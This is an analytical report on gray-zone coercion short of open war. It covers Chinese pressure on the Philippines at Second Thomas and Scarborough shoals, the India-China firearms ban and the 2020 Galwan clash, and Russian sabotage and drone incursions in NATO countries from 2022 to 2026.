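China may have studied Marcos's answer and gone as far as it could without crossing the line he had described. The sequence fits that reading but doesn't prove it. The boarding was more violent than earlier encounters but killed no one, and the boarders used blades although they presumably had access to guns.

But the events of 17 June also fit other explanations. Chinese forces had not killed any Filipinos in these confrontations before the speech, so the lack of deaths that day does not show that the speech restrained them. Pressure at Second Thomas Shoal had been growing for more than a year, and water cannon had injured Filipino sailors earlier in 2024. A new Chinese regulation allowing the coast guard to detain foreigners for up to 60 days had taken effect on 15 June, which may explain the timing better than the speech in Singapore does. China also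 accused the Philippines of bringing building materials to strengthen the ship, and may have wanted only to stop that delivery.

Crews using axes in a scuffle between small boats cannot closely control how much harm they cause, and somebody could easily have bled to death or drowned. Either Chinese commanders accepted that risk, or they had not thought much about Marcos's line, or their crews went beyond their orders. No public record of those orders exists, and we cannot tell from a single incident which explanation is right.

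The sequence is better evidence about the defender, the Philippines. Its red line was the death of a Filipino, and that did not prevent serious violence short of killing. After the violence, a senior Philippine official's first public explanation was that it might have been an accident.

### More ships at Scarborough

The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington think tank, tracks ships by the identification signals they broadcast. *Occupational Risk?* (Sato 2026) uses these signals to count Chinese coast guard ship-days at Scarborough, with each ship counted once for every day it is present.

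| Period | Chinese coast guard ship-days | Average number of ships per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 516 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 1,099 | 3.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 933 | 5.2 |

China averaged 90 ship-days a month in the first half of 2025, and the annual total implies about 93 a month in the second half. The average then rose to 156 a month in early 2026, with a peak of 216 in May. Philippine coast guard and fisheries vessels also came more often, but averaged only 43 ship-days a month in the first half of 2026, up from 30 a year before.

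Sato describes coast guard ships patrolling a perimeter about 30 nautical miles from the shoal, with six to eight militia vessels closer in. The counts are probably too low, since satellite images have revealed ships that were not broadcasting. More frequent broadcasting in 2026 could account for some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain a change this large.

Each extra ship is a very thin slice, since no government would go to war over five coast guard ships at a reef instead of three. No obvious number of ships marks the point where patrolling becomes occupation. Even the accumulation-of-events doctrine would not help the Philippines much, because most of these ship-days involved no attack.

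The additional ships make an accident more likely. Sato found 112 days in the first half of 2026 on which Chinese and Philippine government ships encountered each other near Scarborough. If the chance of a death on each such day is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one death is about 11 percent in six months and 20 percent in a year. If the daily chance is one in two hundred, the yearly chance is 67 percent. If someone died, Marcos would have to decide whether the death was wilful. His wording allows him to avoid a war over an accident, but it also allows China to dispute whether a death was wilful.

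### A nature reserve and a floating platform

China has also been adding regulations and objects at Scarborough. In September 2025 it declared a nature reserve there, which gave it another law to enforce. It installed two buoys the next month, and the Philippine coast guard identified several more objects in May 2026.

On 25 May 2026 the Philippines found a floating platform, six meters square, inside the lagoon. It was the first such structure at the shoal. Filipino officials feared it was the start of a larger construction project and lodged a diplomatic protest. The Chinese embassy described the platform as a temporary facility for studying the ecosystem, and by 17 June it was gone.

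Sato notes that none of this crossed the traditional red lines at Scarborough, which are building a permanent structure and reclaiming land. A floating platform lets China approach the first line without crossing it, since China can tow the platform away if the reaction is too strong. China may have removed this one for that reason, but the removal would also fit the embassy's account, and a Chinese survey ship had been working at the shoal when the platform appeared. Either way, China gave up very little to learn how the Philippines would respond to a structure in the lagoon.

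### July 2026 and after

On 20 July 2026 a Chinese coast guard boat with eight people aboard approached the *Sierra Madre*. Two Philippine rubber boats went out to turn it away, and in the fight that followed a Chinese crew member hit a Filipino sailor on the head with a wooden baton. *China forces fire water cannon at Philippine ships in South China Sea* (ABC News, 2026) reports that two Filipinos were injured. China said the Filipinos had rammed its boat and struck first with oars and poles.

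Each government summoned the other's ambassador. Ynetnews' *Chinese coast guard hits Philippine sailor in South China Sea clash* (2026) calls this unusual despite the many confrontations at sea, and notes that Marcos last summoned China's ambassador in 2023, after a Chinese ship pointed a laser at a Philippine one. Asia Society says China's language had hardened since 2024. The coast guard accused the Filipinos of a "malicious attack", a phrase it had not used in earlier statements about Second Thomas Shoal. If both sides start calling scuffles attacks, each will find it harder to play down the next clash.

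Later that week the confrontations moved to Scarborough Shoal, where Chinese ships used water cannon on 23 and 24 July. Wang (2026), in *Beijing and Manila trade blame over second day of Scarborough Shoal clashes*, reports that ten Philippine and 15 Chinese ships faced each other on the second morning, and that China confirmed using the cannon.

On 18 September a Chinese coast guard ship collided with a Philippine fisheries vessel that was taking fuel to fishermen near Sabina Shoal. AsiaOne's *China vessel rams and damages Philippine boat on refuelling mission* (2026) reports bent railings and damaged deck structures but no injuries. The Philippines called the collision deliberate ramming, while China said the Philippine vessel had cut across the Chinese ship's bow.

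On 5 December China used water cannon against a Philippine coast guard ship much farther north, near the Taiwanese-held Dongsha Islands. In China Daily's *China Coast Guard takes steps after Philippine vessel disrupts marine survey operations* (2026), a Chinese spokesman said the Philippine ship had approached a research vessel despite repeated warnings, and cited China's Coast Guard Law. News reports up to that date mention no Filipino killed by Chinese forces in these confrontations, so Marcos's red line has not been tested.

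### What the Philippines and its ally have tried

Since early 2023 the Philippine coast guard has filmed Chinese actions and published the footage, often taking journalists along. Watson, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese ship shoots water cannon at Philippine vessel with CNN crew*, reported from one such trip during the July clashes. Publicity makes a breach harder to deny and has helped the Philippines win support abroad. In July 2026 the United States and 13 other governments jointly urged China to respect the 2016 award.

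It has not reduced the pressure, though, and China now publishes its own videos. Wilson (2026) compares the two sides' recordings of the baton attack. The Chinese video shows a Filipino sailor waving an oar, while the Philippine video, which is shorter and filmed from a distance, shows the Chinese boat hitting a rubber boat. Neither government has released the complete footage, so viewers can't easily tell who struck first.

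Through escorts and more frequent patrols, the Philippines has kept ships near Scarborough but has not regained access to the shoal. China answered each increase with a bigger one. The United States has occasionally helped directly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, according to Bloomberg, that an American coast guard vessel stood between the two sides at Second Thomas Shoal in July 2026 while the Filipinos retrieved their injured sailor. Sending a coast guard ship let the United States show support without involving its navy, and China makes much the same calculation when it uses its own coast guard. An American aircraft carrier group entered the South China Sea later that week, but China still used water cannon at Scarborough.

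American statements about the treaty have probably helped deter gunfire, though nobody can prove it because China might have held back anyway. They have done little to prevent lesser violence. The 2023 guidelines made clear that the treaty protects coast guard vessels, yet the worst violence at Second Thomas Shoal came the following year. A promise to respond to an armed attack has limited value against an opponent that does not intend to make one, and the United States could not easily convince China that it would respond to every use of a water cannon.

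The most successful reply was a limited, provisional arrangement for supplying the *Sierra Madre*, which the two governments reached in July 2024, a month after the boarding. The Star's *The Philippines says its forces sailed to hotly disputed shoal* (2024) reported that the first trip went ahead on 27 July without a confrontation. By 4 March 2026 the Philippines had completed 13 missions, and its officials said none had involved a dangerous encounter.

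The 13 quiet trips suggest that the deal helped, although some calm might have followed the shock of June 2024 without it. The arrangement probably lasted because it covered a single repeated activity and did not require either side to give up its claim. Because the governments have not published the text, each can tell its own public that it conceded nothing. China says it receives advance notice and can check the cargo, and the Philippines denies this.

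The arrangement covered only supply trips to one reef. Chinese ship-days at Scarborough doubled in the first full year after it. China may have moved its effort to a place where it had made no such promise, or the increase may have had nothing to do with the arrangement. The baton attack happened outside a supply mission. In September 2026 the Philippines accused China of obstructing a delivery, which suggested that the arrangement was breaking down. But on 21 October another delivery reached the *Sierra Madre*, and AsiaOne's *China's coast guard monitors the Philippines resupplying vessel at disputed shoal* (2026) reports that the Chinese coast guard said it had monitored the trip but still called the ship "illegally grounded".

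## The India-China border: a ban on firearms and a deadly fight without them

On the Himalayan border between India and China, each state sees itself as the defender and the other as the challenger. In 1996 they agreed that neither side's soldiers may open fire near the line that separates them. This is close to a bright-line rule, one whose breach anyone can recognize from a few plain facts without judging either side's purposes. On the night of 15 June 2020, soldiers in the Galwan valley kept to the rule but fought with clubs and stones, and at least 24 of them died.

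### The agreements and the missing line

India and China fought a war over their border in 1962, which China won, and they have never agreed where the border runs. The Line of Actual Control is supposed to separate the areas each side holds. India says it is about 3,500 kilometers long, and China says about 2,000. China bases its version on positions it says existed on 7 November 1959. According to Gokhale's *Stabilizing the Border* (2023), the Chinese map of this line was not to scale and came with no detailed description, and India rejected the idea in 1959 and again in 1962.

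India's negotiators got around the problem by separating what each country claimed from where its troops stood. In the *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* (1993), the two governments promised to respect the line and not to "use or threaten to use force against the other by any means". Soldiers who crossed had to go back once the other side cautioned them. Where the governments disagreed about the line's position, they would check it jointly "when necessary".

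The 1996 agreement added the ban on firearms. Its Article VI, quoted by the Indian news site Firstpost, begins "Neither side shall open fire" and applies within two kilometers of the line. The same sentence forbids blasting, hazardous chemicals and hunting with guns or explosives, so it reads partly as a safety rule. In another article, the two sides agreed to exchange maps and acknowledged that some of the agreement could not fully take effect until they had a common understanding of the line.

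India and China never agreed on where the Line of Actual Control (LAC) runs. They exchanged maps of the quieter middle sector, but stopped work on the western sector, in Ladakh, in the spring of 2003 and did not resume it. A Chinese official, Huang Xilian, later said that the attempt had run into difficulties and made the situation more complex. The Hindu's *LAC differences may stall India-China CBMs* reports that he preferred to expand the code of conduct for border troops, while Indian officials replied that the code was already complete and that the line needed clarifying. Both sides had a point, because a vague line favors whichever side is better able to push forward, but exchanging maps gives each side a reason to draw its claim as far forward as it can.

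Read literally, the two-kilometer rule can leave a gap between the two countries' versions of the line. If the versions are 10 kilometers apart, and each country measures two kilometers on either side of its own line, the ban applies on neither map in a six-kilometer-wide strip between them. Rival patrols are most likely to meet in that strip.

India and China's *Modalities for the Implementation of Confidence Building Measures in the Military Field* (2005) required patrols that met face to face to stop, return to their bases and use no force, whatever the reason for the encounter. A 2013 agreement, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, repeated the ban on force for areas with "no common understanding" of the Line of Actual Control and required both sides to prevent any exchange of fire. In practice, the rule became that nobody shoots in a face-off. Soldiers could follow it without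 a map because both sides would hear any shot.

### Taking ground by patrolling it

Since the line was unsettled, each army patrolled as far as it thought its side extended. Regular patrols to a ridge are evidence that the government sending them controls it. The other army can remove that evidence without firing by blocking the path for long enough.

For twenty years this caused little trouble. Gokhale, a former Indian foreign secretary, writes that each side knew roughly where the other patrolled, avoided contact where it could and did not set up new posts in disputed pockets. He writes that China's attitude changed in 2007–08, when its patrols began to take more forward positions. In 2013, according to Deccan Herald, Chinese troops camped in the Depsang area of Ladakh for three weeks before returning to their original position. That October the two governments agreed not to follow each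 other's patrols in disputed areas, a practice that Rediff (2013) says had often caused tension.

Roads mattered as much as patrols. The Chinese side is mostly a high, flat plateau where building is fairly easy, while the Indian side has steep, unstable slopes and heavy snow. China could therefore bring more men to a disputed spot sooner. It used this advantage, along with outposts built to block patrol routes, to stop Indian patrols from reaching places they had visited before, including parts of Depsang, Demchok and Galwan. India was building too, and by 2019 it had finished a road past the mouth of the Galwan valley to its northernmost airstrip. China objected to Indian construction in the valley itself.

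The ban on firearms probably favors the larger force and whichever side arrives first. A few riflemen on a ridge can hold off a much larger force, but in a shoving match the larger force usually wins. The side that arrives first can pitch a tent, and the other side is not allowed to shoot to remove it. Gokhale describes the scuffles growing worse after 2013, with stone-throwing and attacks with nail-studded clubs.

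### The night of 15 June 2020

In April and May 2020 China moved large forces up to the line in eastern Ladakh, and soldiers brawled at Pangong Tso, a lake that the line crosses. On 6 June senior commanders agreed that both sides would pull back in stages. Nine days later an Indian colonel, Santosh Babu, led a party to what the Indian army calls Patrol Point 14, in the Galwan valley, where the Chinese had put up a post. The two sides fought for hours in the dark, above 4,000 meters, with iron rods, clubs and rocks. Men fell or were pushed from the steep banks into the freezing river.

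India announced that Babu and two other soldiers had died, then that 17 more had died of their injuries after exposure to sub-zero temperatures. China gave no figure until February 2021, eight months later, when it named four dead soldiers, one of whom had drowned while crossing the river. Indian officials and some foreign reports have put the Chinese toll much higher, but nobody has produced conclusive evidence. The deaths in this clash were the first in fighting on this border since 1975.

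The two governments disagree about almost everything that led up to the deaths:

| | India's account | China's account |
|---|---|---|
| Where it happened | On India's side of the line | On China's side, since the whole valley is Chinese |
| Who changed the position on the ground | China, by trying to put up a structure | India, by building roads and bridges from April and fortifications in May |
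| Who broke the agreement of 6 June | China | India, by crossing the line again |
| Who began the violence | China, in an action it had planned beforehand | India, by attacking Chinese soldiers who had come to negotiate |

India has the better case about the situation before the clash. Its soldiers had patrolled to that point for years, and it says China's claim to the entire valley went beyond China's own earlier claims. But this does not establish who struck first that night. Each government relies on its own soldiers' testimony, and without an agreed line, both groups may have believed they were evicting intruders.

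On 19 June, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told opposition leaders that nobody had intruded into Indian territory or captured an Indian post, which seemed to fit China's account better than his own foreign ministry's. His office then explained that he had meant the situation after Indian soldiers had foiled an attempted intrusion. Like the Philippine government after the boarding at Second Thomas Shoal, Modi had a reason to minimize the event, because admitting a loss of territory would have created pressure to recover it.

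### Why nobody fired, and what India changed

Indian politicians asked why the soldiers who died had been unarmed. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, replied that they had been carrying weapons, but that by long-standing practice under the 1996 and 2005 agreements, troops did not use firearms in face-offs. H. S. Panag, a retired Indian general, objected that the agreements were meant for managing the border, and that a commander whose soldiers or post are in danger may use every weapon he has. Panag's reading would make the ban much less useful, because in a brawl at night both commanders could reasonably think their men were in danger and open fire.

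Within about a week of the fight, Indian newspapers reported that the army had changed its rules of engagement to let field commanders authorize firearms in extraordinary circumstances. The government did not publish the new rules. Because local officers could now make exceptions to the ban, Chinese troops armed with clubs could no longer assume that Indian troops would respond without firearms.

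A riskier period followed the change. At the end of August, Indian troops occupied a line of heights south of Pangong Tso, the kind of quick move India had accused China of making. On 7 September, soldiers fired near these heights. China said Indian troops had crossed the line and fired warning shots at a Chinese patrol, while India said Chinese troops had tried to close in on an Indian position and fired in the air when they failed. Indian newspapers later reported a second incident north of the lake, with 100 to 200 warning shots. No one was hit, and on 10 September the two foreign ministers agreed in Moscow that their troops should disengage.

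The shots violated the explicit terms of Article VI. They also left a weaker limit, that soldiers may fire but not at people, and a soldier at night can't easily tell whether shots are aimed at him. Even so, the original ban on firing seems to be holding again. In December 2022, several hundred soldiers fought at Yangtse, near Tawang in the eastern sector, and soldiers on both sides were injured, but neither side used guns.

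### Whether the ban failed

There is a straightforward case that the firearms ban failed. At least 24 men died in a place where both governments had promised not to use force. Delhi Policy Group's *Stabilising the Line of Actual Control* (2023) blames Chinese violations for the breakdown of the whole set of confidence-building measures. The ban may even have made the violence more likely, since soldiers who do not expect to be shot will walk up to their opponents and push them. The ban also did nothing to stop either side from moving its positions forward.

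The clubs were a substitution, like the Syrian government's switch from sarin to chlorine, and they too were already unlawful. The 1993 agreement ruled out force "by any means", which plainly includes nail-studded clubs. The soldiers broke this general promise but kept the specific ban on firearms. No series of small steps leads from holding a rifle to firing it, but a general ban on force leaves room to argue about whether it covers pushing, or throwing a stone after someone else has thrown one, and each answer leads to something slightly worse.

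The evidence for the opposite view is that nobody on either side is known to have fired, although hundreds of men fought for hours and some saw their commander killed. An earlier clash suggests what might have followed if someone had. In September 1967, a scuffle over a wire fence at Nathu La, a pass in Sikkim, turned into several days of machine-gun and artillery fire. More than 80 Indian soldiers died there and at a nearby pass, along with a disputed number of Chinese. Only China had nuclear weapons then, whereas both countries had them in 2020, but nuclear weapons had not stopped India and Pakistan from using artillery on each other over mountain posts at Kargil.

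If a clash with rifles would kill ten times as many people as one with clubs, the partial ban on firearms saves lives unless it makes deadly clashes more than ten times as common. Only one clash on this border is known to have killed anyone since 1996. The case for the ban is stronger if gunfire also risks a wider war.

It is harder to show that the ban caused the restraint. Nobody had died in fighting on the border for 21 years before the 1996 agreement, so the two governments may have written down an existing habit. Both also had strong reasons to avoid a war, with or without a treaty. But the governments' wishes can't fully explain why nobody fired at Galwan, because one frightened soldier could have started a gunfight. Training and standing orders probably helped prevent shooting, and those orders followed the agreements.

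The ban on firearms kept a violent night from becoming a battle. It could not settle who held the valley, and both sides reinforced heavily after the clash. By late 2023 each still had more than 50,000 troops in the western sector. Gokhale recommends keeping the existing protocols for face-offs and adding new ones, including zones that neither side's main force enters and patrols on a schedule that both sides know in advance.

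### The 2024 patrol agreement and the tension in Arunachal Pradesh

By July 2023 the armies had separated at five places in Ladakh, including Galwan. At several of them they created buffer zones where neither side patrols. These zones prevent fights, but when both sides pull back after a challenger's advance, the defender can still lose ground. If India used to patrol five kilometers beyond its last post and now stops at the post, it has lost the use of that ground even if China does not occupy it. Gokhale warns that such zones should span both sides of a disputed point, not just India's side.

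On 21 October 2024 India announced an agreement on patrols at Depsang and Demchok, the two remaining places. Modi and President Xi Jinping met in Russia two days later, and patrols resumed within weeks. The governments have not published the terms. Indian press reports described small patrols, with each side notifying the other in advance. The Pioneer's *India-China Boundary Talks* (2026) credits the deal with restoring patrolling and grazing in the two areas.

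The troops have been slower to leave. India's defense ministry reported that China significantly reduced its deployment in 2025 but still had ten brigade-sized forces in areas along the line (Pasricha, 2026, *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*). The 2005 protocol puts a brigade group at about 5,000 soldiers. At that size, the ten forces would total some 50,000. India gave no figures for its own troops.

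Relations improved further in 2026. In August India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, met China's foreign minister for the 25th round of boundary talks, which left the boundary unchanged. Hindustan Times' *India, China discuss peace along LAC, border delimitation* (2026) reports that Doval credited peace on the border for the return to normal ties. Xi visited New Delhi in September, his first trip to India in seven years.

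Meanwhile, at the other end of the line, Indian and Chinese patrols reportedly met in late July near the village of Taksing in Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Chinese soldiers reportedly returned in early August and pitched tents. India's defense establishment called the claim unverified. The state's home minister had already dismissed talk of encroachment. The New Indian Express' *'Social media rumours'* (2026) traces that talk to a local association that said Chinese activity had been growing for 15 years.

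Officials then contradicted one another. On 22 October the head of India's border police, Shatrujeet Kapur, told his men that face-offs had occurred at several places in Arunachal Pradesh and were continuing. Unnamed sources said the next day that he had meant no specific incident, according to *'No specific incident'* (IANS, 2026). Yet the foreign ministry blamed Chinese departures from established patrolling patterns, according to *India says Chinese deviation from established patrolling patterns disturbs LAC situation* (Jacob, 2026). *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs ‘transgression, not intrusion’* (Sultan, 2026) reports that the state's chief minister, Pema Khandu, pointed out that both armies' patrols cross the line. China describes its patrols as routine, according to *China’s Arunachal Gambit* (Roy Chowdhury, 2026).

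Military talks on the eastern sector began on 6 September and had paused by late November. Bhattacharjya (2026), in *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions*, quotes a source who said that "de-escalation was visible". Villagers near Taksing disagree. They told the BBC that Chinese troops had occupied their traditional grazing land and kept them from retrieving their yaks. Mehta (2026), in *‘We Want To Take Our Land Back’*, describes the allegation as unverified. If it is true, China has taken the pasture by camping on it, as its soldiers camped at Depsang for three weeks in 2013, and India cannot drive them off without breaking the agreements itself.

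## Russian sabotage and drones in NATO countries, 2022 to 2026

Russia targets the railway that carries Western aid from Poland to Ukraine, using different methods on each side of the border (Makowiec, 2026, *From drone strikes to sabotage*). In Ukraine, it openly hits locomotives and stations with drones and missiles. In Poland, which NATO's Article 5 protects, it uses reconnaissance, recruited saboteurs and propaganda.

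Russia has made the same substitution across much of Europe since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It is a single state challenging NATO, whose 32 member governments must agree before they act together.

Russia denies the whole campaign. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected the charge of hybrid war in September 2026, and Russian officials usually respond to specific accusations by alleging Russophobia or a lack of evidence. These denials have little credibility because Putin denied using Russian troops in Crimea in 2014 and later admitted it. But that false denial doesn't prove that Russia carried out other operations, so each case needs its own evidence.

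### Arson, cables, jamming and drones

| Type | A court or government blames Russia | Suspected | Accident or another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arson and parcels | London warehouse and Vilnius shop, 2024; DHL parcels, 2024 | Many other fires | |
| Undersea cables | | Finland–Estonia power cable, December 2024 | Latvia–Sweden data cable, January 2025 |
| Satellite jamming | Repeated interference over the Baltic | Ursula von der Leyen's flight to Bulgaria, August 2025 | |
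| Drones, missiles and aircraft | Drones over Poland and jets over Estonia, September 2025 | Drones at Copenhagen Airport, September 2025 | Missile that killed two Poles, November 2022 |

The evidence is strongest for arson, because police often catch the arsonists. In March 2024 a group of men burned a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organizer, a young Briton, Dylan Earl, admitted working for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, and a court jailed him for 17 years. In May 2024 a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius, and a Lithuanian court later convicted him. Prosecutors said his handlers had promised him 10,000 euros and a used BMW.

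In July 2024, packages sent from Vilnius caught fire at DHL sites in Leipzig and Birmingham and near Warsaw. If one had ignited in flight, it could have brought down a cargo plane. Lithuanian prosecutors blamed people linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

The evidence of Russian sabotage is weakest for undersea cables. On 25 December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across the power cable between Finland and Estonia. Finland charged the captain and two officers, but a Helsinki court dismissed the case because the damage lay outside Finnish waters. The court therefore never decided whether they had acted deliberately. A month later another ship cut a cable between Latvia and Sweden, and Swedish prosecutors blamed bad weather, poor equipment and poor seamanship.

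Jamming of satellite navigation is easy to detect, but its purpose is hard to establish. Estonia and its neighbors blame Russia for jamming that led Finnair to suspend flights to Tartu in 2024. Russia jams signals to protect its bases from Ukrainian drones, so some of the disruption may be a side effect. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, flew to Bulgaria in August 2025, her office reported suspected Russian jamming, but Bulgaria's prime minister later said there was no evidence of it.

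A mistake in November 2022 shows why governments hesitate to assign blame when a missile or drone lands on their territory. A missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early news reports called it Russian. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders had concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defense missile.

### Recruited proxies and the problem of proof

After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, and Russia began to hire local people instead. Russian officers carried out 64 percent of recorded incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024, according to figures from the risk consultancy Dragonfly reported in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026). Russia finds the replacements in criminal networks or on messaging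 apps, and they usually deal with the officer through an intermediary.

Before a government can hold Russia legally responsible for an arson attack, police usually have to identify the person who lit the fire, then the recruiter, then the officer behind the recruiter, and finally find some sign that the officer had orders. A criminal court can convict the arsonist after the first step or two.

In the London case, Earl's Wagner contact complained that Earl had burned the warehouse without approval and said it would now be impossible to pay him. It is clear that the attack served Russia and that Earl had been talking to its agents, but a lawyer for Moscow could argue that nobody had ordered the fire that night.

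Proxies have drawbacks for Russia too. They are often incompetent, they keep incriminating messages on their phones, and they cannot judge how much harm they will do. A state that hires such amateurs gives up some control over whether its actions stay below the threshold of armed attack. Some recruits may also be more violent than arsonists. Hybrid War Tracker's *Weekly Brief* (2026), an automated digest without individual human review, reports that in November 2026 Denmark accused Russian intelligence of using gang members in an attempt to kill a Ukrainian-American. Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer, Henry Wilkinson, sees growing signs of lethal intent.

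### Four incidents

| Incident | Who blamed Russia, and how fast | What stayed uncertain | Treaty article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones over Poland, 9–10 September 2025 | Poland, within hours | Whether Russia sent them deliberately | Article 4 |
| Polish railway explosion, 15 November 2025 | Poland, in three days | Who in Russia gave the order | None |
| Drone in Galați, Romania, 29 May 2026 | Romania, within hours | Whether Russia meant to hit Romania | Unclear; Romania informed its allies |
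| Drone near Wunstorf, Germany, found by 14 September 2026 | Investigators were checking a Russian link after about a week | When the drone arrived and who sent it | No known use |

In September 2025, about 20 drones crossed into Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several, the first time in this war that NATO forces had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4, and the allies held them the same day. Two days later, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that moved more aircraft and air defenses to its eastern members.

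The drones that entered Poland were clearly Russian, so the dispute was over whether Russia had sent them there deliberately. Russia's defense ministry said it had planned no strikes on Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. President Trump said the incursion might have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said it was not.

The number of drones that entered Poland gives Tusk's view some support. Russia launched about 400 drones that night. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of straying into Poland, the expected number would be about four, and 20 would be almost impossible. But jamming can mislead many drones at once, in which case their errors are not independent and the calculation fails.

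In November 2025, an explosive charge went off under a freight train near the village of Mika, on the line between Warsaw and Lublin. Nobody died. Two days later Tusk called it "an unprecedented act of sabotage" (Adamowski, 2025, *Poland sends forces to probe Ukraine rail link blown up in ‘sabotage’*). On the third day the government said it suspected two Ukrainians working for Russia (Ciobanu, 2025, *Ukrainians working for Russia suspected in railway blast, Poland says*). The foreign minister then named the GRU (Adamowski, 2025, *Polish foreign minister fingers Russia’s GRU in rail track blast*). By then both men had escaped to Belarus.

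The court case has moved more slowly than the fast police investigation. Almost a year passed before prosecutors charged a third Ukrainian with helping the two men, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland indicts Ukrainian man for assisting in rail sabotage* (2026). They accuse him of driving one of the men to scout the line two months before the explosion, according to h.ua's *Польща передала до суду обвинувачний акт у диверсії проти залізниці* (2026). They also say the pair fixed two metal objects to the track at a second site, Gołąb, that could have derailed a train.

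Poland responded to the bombing by closing the last Russian consulate in the country and sending soldiers to guard railways, but it did not invoke Article 4. This was a modest response to an attack that could have killed many people. A legal test based on scale and effects favors an attacker whose bomb does less damage than it could have.

**Galați, May 2026.** A Russian attack drone struck an apartment building in Galați, a Romanian city on the Danube near Ukrainian ports that Russia often bombs. Romania's foreign ministry called it a grave and irresponsible escalation by Russia and notified the allies and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, which a government can do without invoking any article of the North Atlantic Treaty. Realitatea.NET's *România a informat aliații si Secretarul General al NATO despre drona căzută* (2026) reported this soon after seven that morning.

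Romania could tell from the wreckage whose drone it was, but not where its operators had meant it to go. It responded by asking for better air defenses. Six allies, including the United States, had offered anti-drone equipment by mid-June, according to Romania Insider's *Portugal, Slovakia to provide drone defense equipment to Romania, president says* (2026). On 16 August Romania shot down a drone that had flown in from Moldova, the fourth Russian drone it had destroyed over its territory, according to Romania Insider's *Romania shoots down fourth Russian drone on national territory* (2026). Air defense is a good response to attacks disguised as accidents because a country can shoot down a drone without knowing what its operator intended.

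On 14 September 2026, police learned of a drone wreck about a kilometer from the Wunstorf air base, where Germany keeps its A400M transport planes. They did not know whose it was, according to Meduza's *Drone wreckage discovered just one kilometer from Wunstorf military airfield near Hanover* (2026). Federal prosecutors had taken over the case by 18 September. The Insider's *German prosecutors open new investigation after drone wreckage found near military base* (2026) reports that the drone was the same model as one found in August beside a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport. Germany blames Russia for the Leipzig incident. Investigators then found what was probably explosive material a few meters from the Wunstorf wreck, according to The Insider's *Drone and suspected explosives found near Bundeswehr base* (2026).

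This looks like a failed Russian attack, but *Explosives found meters from the drone that crashed* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the drone may have lain there for up to two years. If so, the discovery raises the number of known attacks without showing that Russia did anything new in 2026. A matching design is also weaker evidence than a suspect or an intercepted order. Germany would have struggled to ask its allies for a collective response to an attack it could not date.

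### What the counts can prove

The Associated Press keeps a map of incidents since the invasion that Western officials have blamed on Russia or its ally Belarus. ABC News' *NATO chief calls for calm* (2026) gives the totals as 59 in March 2025 and more than 200 in September 2026. The average rate rose from about 1.6 incidents a month in the first 37 months to about eight a month in the next 18, when at least 142 more incidents followed.

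Part of that fivefold rise may come from how attacks are found and counted. Police look harder for sabotage once they expect it, governments are more willing to accuse Russia publicly, and investigators solve old cases. The Wunstorf drone would be added to such a list in 2026 even if it crashed in 2024. The map also leaves out attacks that nobody has traced, and counts a burned shop the same as a bomb under a train.

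Other counts also show an increase. Dragonfly reports a 62 percent rise in Russian-linked attacks. *Why Russia Could Escalate Hybrid Warfare Against Europe* (Beznosiuk and Benson, 2026) cites intelligence reports of a fourfold rise in sabotage in 2024, and *Russia Launching Near-Daily Attacks Across Europe* (Ljunggren, 2026) describes attacks as part of everyday life. The totals clearly depend a great deal on how an incident is defined. Hybrid War Tracker logged 52 "signals" in one November week, about six times what the AP map gained in an average month.

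The map is much stronger evidence of a Russian campaign than of Russian responsibility for any single incident on it. If each of 200 attributions had a 90% chance of being right, about 20 would be wrong, but there would be no reasonable doubt that Russia was behind most of the incidents. This assumes that the errors are independent. If officials blame Russia for each new fire partly because of the earlier ones, a long list of attributions is weaker evidence than it seems.

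A count of incidents also can't measure how close Russia is to the Article 5 threshold, because one crashed airliner may matter more to the allies than two hundred small fires.

### How NATO decides

Consultations under Article 4 take place in the North Atlantic Council, where all members sit. Allies had requested them nine times by the end of September 2025. Estonia made the ninth request that month, after three Russian fighters flew in its airspace for 12 minutes. Russia said the jets had stayed over neutral waters. Article 4 does not require members to act after consulting, which makes it easy to use but limits what it can deter.

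NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacked country must ask for collective action or agree to it, and NATO publishes no list of incidents that would qualify, as Gelderland Magazine's *Rusland voert hybride druk op Europa op* (2026) explains. NATO's Council decides by consensus, so one doubtful government can delay or block a joint decision, although any ally may help the attacked country on its own.

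NATO leaders declared in 2016 that hybrid attacks could lead them to invoke Article 5. In 2021 they added that several cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack, a version of the accumulation-of-events doctrine. On 30 November 2026 a senior NATO official repeated that hybrid attacks could reach the level of Article 5, according to Charter97's *В НАТО жестко предупредили РФ* (2026). In these statements, neither the leaders nor the official defined that level.

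A vague threshold deters poorly if the challenger doubts that the defender will fight. Fix and Harris, in *Defending Europe if Russia Steps Out of the Gray Zone*, think that Russia might use a small, open attack to show that the United States would not honor its guarantee to defend its allies. Beznosiuk and Benson describe a harder case, in which deniable troops like those Russia used in Ukraine in 2014 seize a little territory near the Estonian city of Narva and leave the allies to argue over whether Article 5 applies.

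In September 2026 the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said he did not think the incidents were "at a volume" that meant the start of a conflict. "We haven't reached that threshold," he said, and he warned against overreacting.

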